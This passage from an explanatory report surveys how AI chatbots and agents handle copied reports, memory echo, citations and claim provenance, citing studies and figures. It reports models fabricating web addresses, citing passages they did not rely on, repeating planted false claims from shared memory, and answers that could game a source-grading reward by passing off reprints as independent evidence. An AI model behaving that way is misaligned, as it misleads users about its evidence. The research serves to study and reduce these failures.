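Shao and colleagues also tried a more careful note explaining that a copy adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note never increased any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002. But it reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error on verbatim copies by only 0.003, about a tenth as much as the stricter instruction.

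The strong models' accuracy depended partly on the prompt giving exact figures for dependence. When the researchers replaced these figures with a verbal description, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, down from all 998. The best test for a developer is therefore to run a system with and without the instruction on real questions with known answers and compare the errors.

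Grouping articles by publisher can cause the same problem. If the consumer magazine had tested three units of the same water filter and published an article on each, keeping only one article would discard two measurements. Grouping by copied text would usually avoid this, because each article would contain its own figures.

Training can also teach a model to use a list of which report came from which. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) describes two small models that learned to keep their answer unchanged when a report merely relayed earlier evidence, and to change it when a report added a new observation. After eight relays of the same evidence, their answers had drifted about 90% less than those of models trained only to give the right probabilities, and they still responded to new evidence. But the prompts stated which reports were relays,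 and the paper treats identifying relays as a separate problem.

### An agent's own notes

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, often saves notes and retrieves them later. If it retrieves an old note, summarises it and saves the summary, its memory holds two notes with the same origin. After several rounds, most of what it retrieves on the subject may come from a single earlier answer.

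Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested four memory systems on 190 questions. They planted a note containing an outdated answer and had each system retrieve it six times, either only reading the note or also saving a new one after each retrieval. They then added a verified correction. After that, systems that had only read the note never gave the outdated answer, while those that had saved new notes gave it in 19.5% to 23.2% of cases, depending on the memory system. The old notes stayed almost as prominent through 30 further searches, although the system saved no more notes.

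The researchers' remedy first selects one note from each family of notes with a shared origin, then excludes families that a verified correction has replaced. It prompts the model to prefer verified facts and checks the answer against those facts. This raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

On its own, selecting one note per family lowered accuracy to 65.1%. It could discard useful notes and still leave the outdated answer in the prompt. Most of the full method's benefit came from supplying the verified fact. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it removed old information and had nothing to replace it with. It also reduced accuracy on travel planning, where agents had not been repeating old answers.

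In these tests, the benchmark supplied the family labels. A working system would have to record them as it saved each note, which is easier than reconstructing them later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, argues that stored memories need a record of their source, how long they remain valid and whether anything contradicts them.

Tracing can help when the first search returns mostly copies. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, built a system that estimates how many independent sources lie behind the notes it has retrieved. It assigns the notes to groups, scores each group by its most strongly matching note, and converts the scores into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. The estimated number of sources is

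1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With two equally strong groups, this gives 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2, whether a group contains one note or ten. If the estimate is too low, the system can search again in different words or trace a note back to the one it came from.

When copied notes outnumbered the evidence for the correct answer, this system found the correct answer 71.2% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 38.7% for ordinary retrieval. When it could not follow notes back, the figure was 64.8%. It also processed more than four times as much text per question as ordinary retrieval. The researchers made the copies themselves and recorded their links, and a system with poorer records would lack those links.

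The risk grows when several agents share a memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which six agents proposed claims for a shared store and another model answered questions using only that store. If the store contained a false claim and nothing contradicted it, the model repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of tests. The memory tool Mem0 merged many duplicate entries, but false claims remained in the store about as often as they did without it. Merging five copies of a false claim still leaves one copy, which was enough for the model to repeat it.

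### True news with a single source

The strictest form of origin counting rejects any claim with fewer than two origins. This would exclude many true news stories, since they often begin with one reporter, one document or one laboratory. In the filter example, it would reject both figures, because the company is the only origin for 99% and the magazine is the only origin for 71%.

In the simulated stream, requiring two chains blocked more true claims when more of them had a single source. The rule let through 80% of true claims when 20% had a single source, but only 22% when 80% did. Over the same range, showing phi4 one report per chain reduced the share of true claims accepted by only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, because this method removes extra copies but still lets the judge accept a claim with one report.

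The shared-memory experiment had an even worse result. Rules that merged or discounted copies admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones, probably because many true claims had one source, while reworded copies made some false claims appear to have two. A rule that accepted recent claims from sources labelled authoritative, unless something contradicted them, did better. The model that relied on the store then repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of tests. But Li, Wang and colleagues found that false claims could get past this rule if their sources were labelled authoritative, which is how source laundering works.

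Whether filtering is worthwhile also depends on how common copied lies are. On the real articles, it cost phi4 2.4 of every 100 true claims and stopped about 47 of every 100 reprinted lies. If losing a true claim does as much harm as accepting a false one, the two balance when about 5% of all claims are reprinted lies:

0.024 × 0.95 ≈ 0.47 × 0.05

For Llama 3.2, the break-even point is about 17%. Requiring two chains is better than accepting everything only when at least about a third of all claims are reprinted lies. An ordinary news feed probably contains far fewer, but search results on a subject that a propaganda network has flooded might contain more.

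These calculations assume that a system must either accept or discard a claim. Metales and colleagues suggest that a model that trains on news could instead set a single-source claim aside until more evidence arrives. A chatbot usually has to answer at once, but it can still use the claim while counting it as only one report. For the magazine's test, it would give the 71% figure the weight of one laboratory measurement, however many sites had reprinted it.

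## Showing the origin of a claim in the answer

A link beside the sentence "The filter removes 99% of lead" can mean that the system retrieved the page, that the page contains the claim, that the model relied on the page to write the sentence, or that the claim began there. None of these guarantees the next. A newspaper's reprint of the filter manufacturer's press release could meet the first three conditions even though the claim began with the manufacturer.

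### Pages retrieved and pages cited

Chatbots sometimes answer without searching the web. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to the decision to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

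Models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Without a search, an answer usually has no source to display. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four companies' models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search turned off. Of the answers that showed some knowledge of a story, 92% gave no source.

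A model can also make up a web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3% to 13%, while Amani and colleagues, who tested different systems, found 1% to 2%. A reader can at least discover this error by clicking the link.

Pages that a system retrieved but did not cite are harder to see. Amani and colleagues examined 171,264 conversations with four chatbots, donated by 613 people. Grok cited 1.8% of the pages its searches returned, ChatGPT 13.3%, Claude 19.9% and DeepSeek 34.1%. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because many search results are irrelevant.

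The logs behind such figures may also be incomplete. In about 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave to real questions in March and April 2025, Perplexity's models typically retrieved ten pages and left five uncited. OpenAI's models seemed to cite nearly everything they retrieved. But 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the logs, so OpenAI had probably removed many uncited pages too.

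### Whether the page contains the claim

Amani and colleagues also split answers into individual claims and had a model check each one against the retrieved pages. The link right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the chatbot and the setup. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. A further 15% to 20% or more had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims tended to be less accurate. Human checkers agreed with the model's judgments of support 93% of the time.

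Tests of research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, give much better figures. In one benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These figures cover only claims with a citation, whereas Amani and colleagues counted all claims. An answer with two accurately cited claims and eight uncited ones would score 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

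For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries read whole answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. This category includes more than links that fail to support a claim.

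### Whether the model relied on the page

A model can accurately cite a page that it didn't use to write its answer. It may write a sentence from memory, or from one page, and then cite a different page that seems to match. Researchers call this *post-rationalisation*.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization in citations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

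A repeat of this test used questions from four collections. The model switched its citation to the passage containing the planted words for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) in the three collections based on Wikipedia, and for 25 of 864 (3%) in the one based on other web pages. Apart from the planted words, the prompt was identical to the original, so without them the model would have cited the original passage again.

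The researchers also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None did detectably better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points. This makes sense because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

In some of these cases, the citation may have been reasonable. Once the researchers had added the words, the cartoon passage did state who plays the Joker, so a model told to answer from the passages could fairly cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. They also tested only small models and turned off the agents' own searches. Still, a model that picks citations by matching words would tend to cite the copy worded most like its answer. For the water filter, that could well be the reprint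 that dropped "the company said".

### Whether the claim began there

The best-known test of whether chatbots can find an original article is now mainly of historical interest. The Tow Center published it in March 2025 in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results.

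The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. Grok 3's answers to its 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. Some tools found the right story but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, which may be why ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article.

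The closest successor suggests that chatbots have become much better at finding news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The best four scored between 90.4% and 95.6%. Scores fell by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from. Failures to find the right page caused more than 70% of errors.

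But these questions tested whether a chatbot knew what the BBC had reported, and it could answer correctly from a copy. The study therefore doesn't show whether the problem the Tow Center found has gone away. The citation data suggest that part of the problem remains. When answering questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and they did worst in that language.

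*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring circular reporting in a working product. The study examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed a check for correctness. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same origin. Each link might well have supported its claim, so an ordinary citation check would have missed the problem.

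A chatbot can also find a source without naming it in its answer. Bridgman and Owen asked models with search turned on about 140 Canadian articles. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources, the share that named one rose to between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. Developers could therefore have chatbots name outlets by default. This alone wouldn't identify the origin of a claim, because the models often found a free version of a story instead of the paywalled original.

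### A source statement for answers

A chatbot could add a short statement about where its main claim began. The format below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It adapts two intelligence practices, the Admiralty Code's separate grades and Directive 206's summary of how sources relate to each other. The example assumes someone asks about bixonimania today and the chatbot finds the retracted *Cureus* paper.

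| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First known origin | A blog post by Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team, which invented the condition |
| Date | 16 March 2024 |
| Independent origins | 1 |
| Reports in between | A preprint by the same team, under an invented author's name |
| Source reliability | E: the preprint's lead author does not exist |
| Information credibility | 5: the people who first made the claim say it is false |

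This statement relies on hindsight, since the chatbot could not have named the team in May 2024. It could have given the date of the blog post, one known origin and an F for an author with no record. A program that read the second preprint in full would have found that its participants were "made-up", which justifies a 5. A program that read only the abstract might have given a 6 because it had no basis to judge. Even from that statement, the reader would have learned that nobody outside one untraceable group had reported the disease.

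If a claim's origin can't be traced, the first field should read "origin not found". An example is Google's nonexistent "Perspective" update of September 2025, which two marketing blogs described but nobody has traced to its first appearance. The number of independent origins would then be "unknown" rather than 2. Even when an origin is found, the word "known" is needed because a search may miss the earliest page and a publisher can put a false date on a page.

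To state a claim's origin, the system would have to read the pages in the prompt, group copies, follow attributions such as "the company said" back to the company, and search for earlier uses of distinctive words or figures. Doing this for every sentence would be slow, so a developer might limit it to the claim that answers the question.

Part of this work is already possible. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge how well an answer handles its sources, including whether they have separate origins. On a test set of 1,160 answers, most of them altered to contain a particular fault or strength, its final grade was exactly right 83.9% of the time. The researchers then used its grades as rewards to train another model, which received the same documents as before but learned to write better answers from them. A separate judge's average grade for these answers rose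 from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7.

Under this reward, an answer needs at least two independent origins to score above 3. If every retrieved page comes from one press release, an honest answer cannot score above 3, but an answer that presents reprints as separate evidence might. Zhao and colleagues recognise this risk. A reward for source statements should instead give full marks to an answer that correctly reports a single origin.

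Putting the statement of origin in the prompt could also distort the answer, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a note about copies as a warning and rejected true claims. Software could add the statement after the model has finished, but the answer might still begin "Several outlets report", so a developer would need to check that the answer and the statement agree.

### Who would assign the grades

Models are not yet reliable enough to grade sources by themselves. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, compared nine models' ratings of news sites with those of human experts. The models agreed closely with one another (average rank correlation 0.79) but only moderately with the experts (0.50). Their agreement with one another is weak evidence of accuracy because they learned from much of the same text. All nine favoured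 left-leaning American outlets relative to the experts' ratings, and telling a model to take a partisan role produced a strong bias towards that side. Newer models may do better than the nine tested.

The alternative is to use ratings made by people. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser add-on to display its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In the company's example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS, and the add-on displayed a score of 15 out of 100 with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". Only people who install the add-on see the scores, because OpenAI and Google did not build the feature into their chatbots. NewsGuard showed that the scores can appear beside citations but reported no test of whether they changed what anyone believed.

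The scores also cover only one of the two things in the proposed statement. NewsGuard judges a whole outlet by nine journalistic criteria, so its score is closer to the Admiralty Code's letter, which rates the source, than to its number, which rates the information. A false claim on TASS would appear beside TASS's score of 15, but the same claim reprinted in a respected newspaper would appear beside the newspaper's score. If the reprint had dropped TASS's name, showing that score would make the laundering more effective.

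In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) found that six sets of expert ratings of news domain quality generally correlated well. This makes it less likely that one company's scores are arbitrary or reflect only its own politics. But raters who apply similar criteria or read one another's work can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are right.

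NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in which outlets pass. Besides selling its ratings, it runs a chatbot that uses 12,000 publishers it considers reliable, and the Pew Research Center reports that the company plans to share revenue with the publishers whose work the chatbot uses. A favourable rating could therefore be worth money to a publisher. This is a good reason for someone without a stake to recheck a random sample of the ratings and publish the disagreements, though it is not evidence that any ratings are improper.

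According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so much of the failure rate depended on what Forum AI counted as bias or a poor source.

### Whether readers would use it

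Few readers open the source links that AI answers already give them. A Pew analysis of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Convenience seems to be a large part of the reason. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, told CJR (2026) that people who get news from AI know the answers are imperfect but like getting a short answer quickly. Many could use help, since only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew they find it easy to work out what is true.

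Readers can see a label in the answer without clicking, but the best test of such labels was discouraging. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned some participants in a large American sample to install NewsGuard's add-on, which displayed ratings in their search results and social media feeds. After about three weeks, they found no measurable average change in the quality of the news people read or in their belief in false claims, although the people who had read the most unreliable news did seem to move towards better sources.

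That experiment came before chatbots, and a label might matter more beside a single answer than in a long list of results. The labels also rated outlets, whereas a source statement would give a specific fact, such as that four articles came from one company. An experiment could compare how ordinary links, outlet scores and source statements affect what readers believe. It should include true claims with a single source, because a statement that makes readers doubt everything would not help them.

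### Signed files and marked text

Two technical standards are sometimes proposed as solutions to the provenance problem. One comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its software attaches a record to a photograph, video or document, with details such as who made it and with which program. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the issuer signs the record with a private key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature.

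A valid signature proves that the holder of that key issued the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since. If the filter company signed its press release, a reader could be sure it came from the company but would learn nothing about whether the filter works. A C2PA record can also list the files used to make a new one, which would help trace copies if every publisher took part. But a reporter who retypes the 99% figure creates a new article without the company's record, and the newspaper's signature proves only that the newspaper published it.

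The other method marks text as a model writes it. In the version that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret rule uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" words and others. The model then slightly favours green ones. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, and G of a text's T words are green, the detector calculates

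z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text should have about 100 green words by chance. If it has 130, z is 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 such texts.

A high score is good evidence that a model using this rule wrote the text. A low score proves little, because the writer may have used another model or reworded the output. Neither score shows whether the text is true, since a model may have accurately summarized a laboratory test and a person may have typed out the company's false claim.

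The EU's labelling rules have the same limits. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide text, image, audio or video generators to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Companies that provide chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally for deepfakes, or for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose it. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

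Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty. If a newspaper has a model rewrite the filter company's press release and an editor approves the result, the newspaper does not have to tell readers that AI wrote it. If the newspaper published it without review, the label would disclose that AI wrote the article but not that the article was based on the company's press release.
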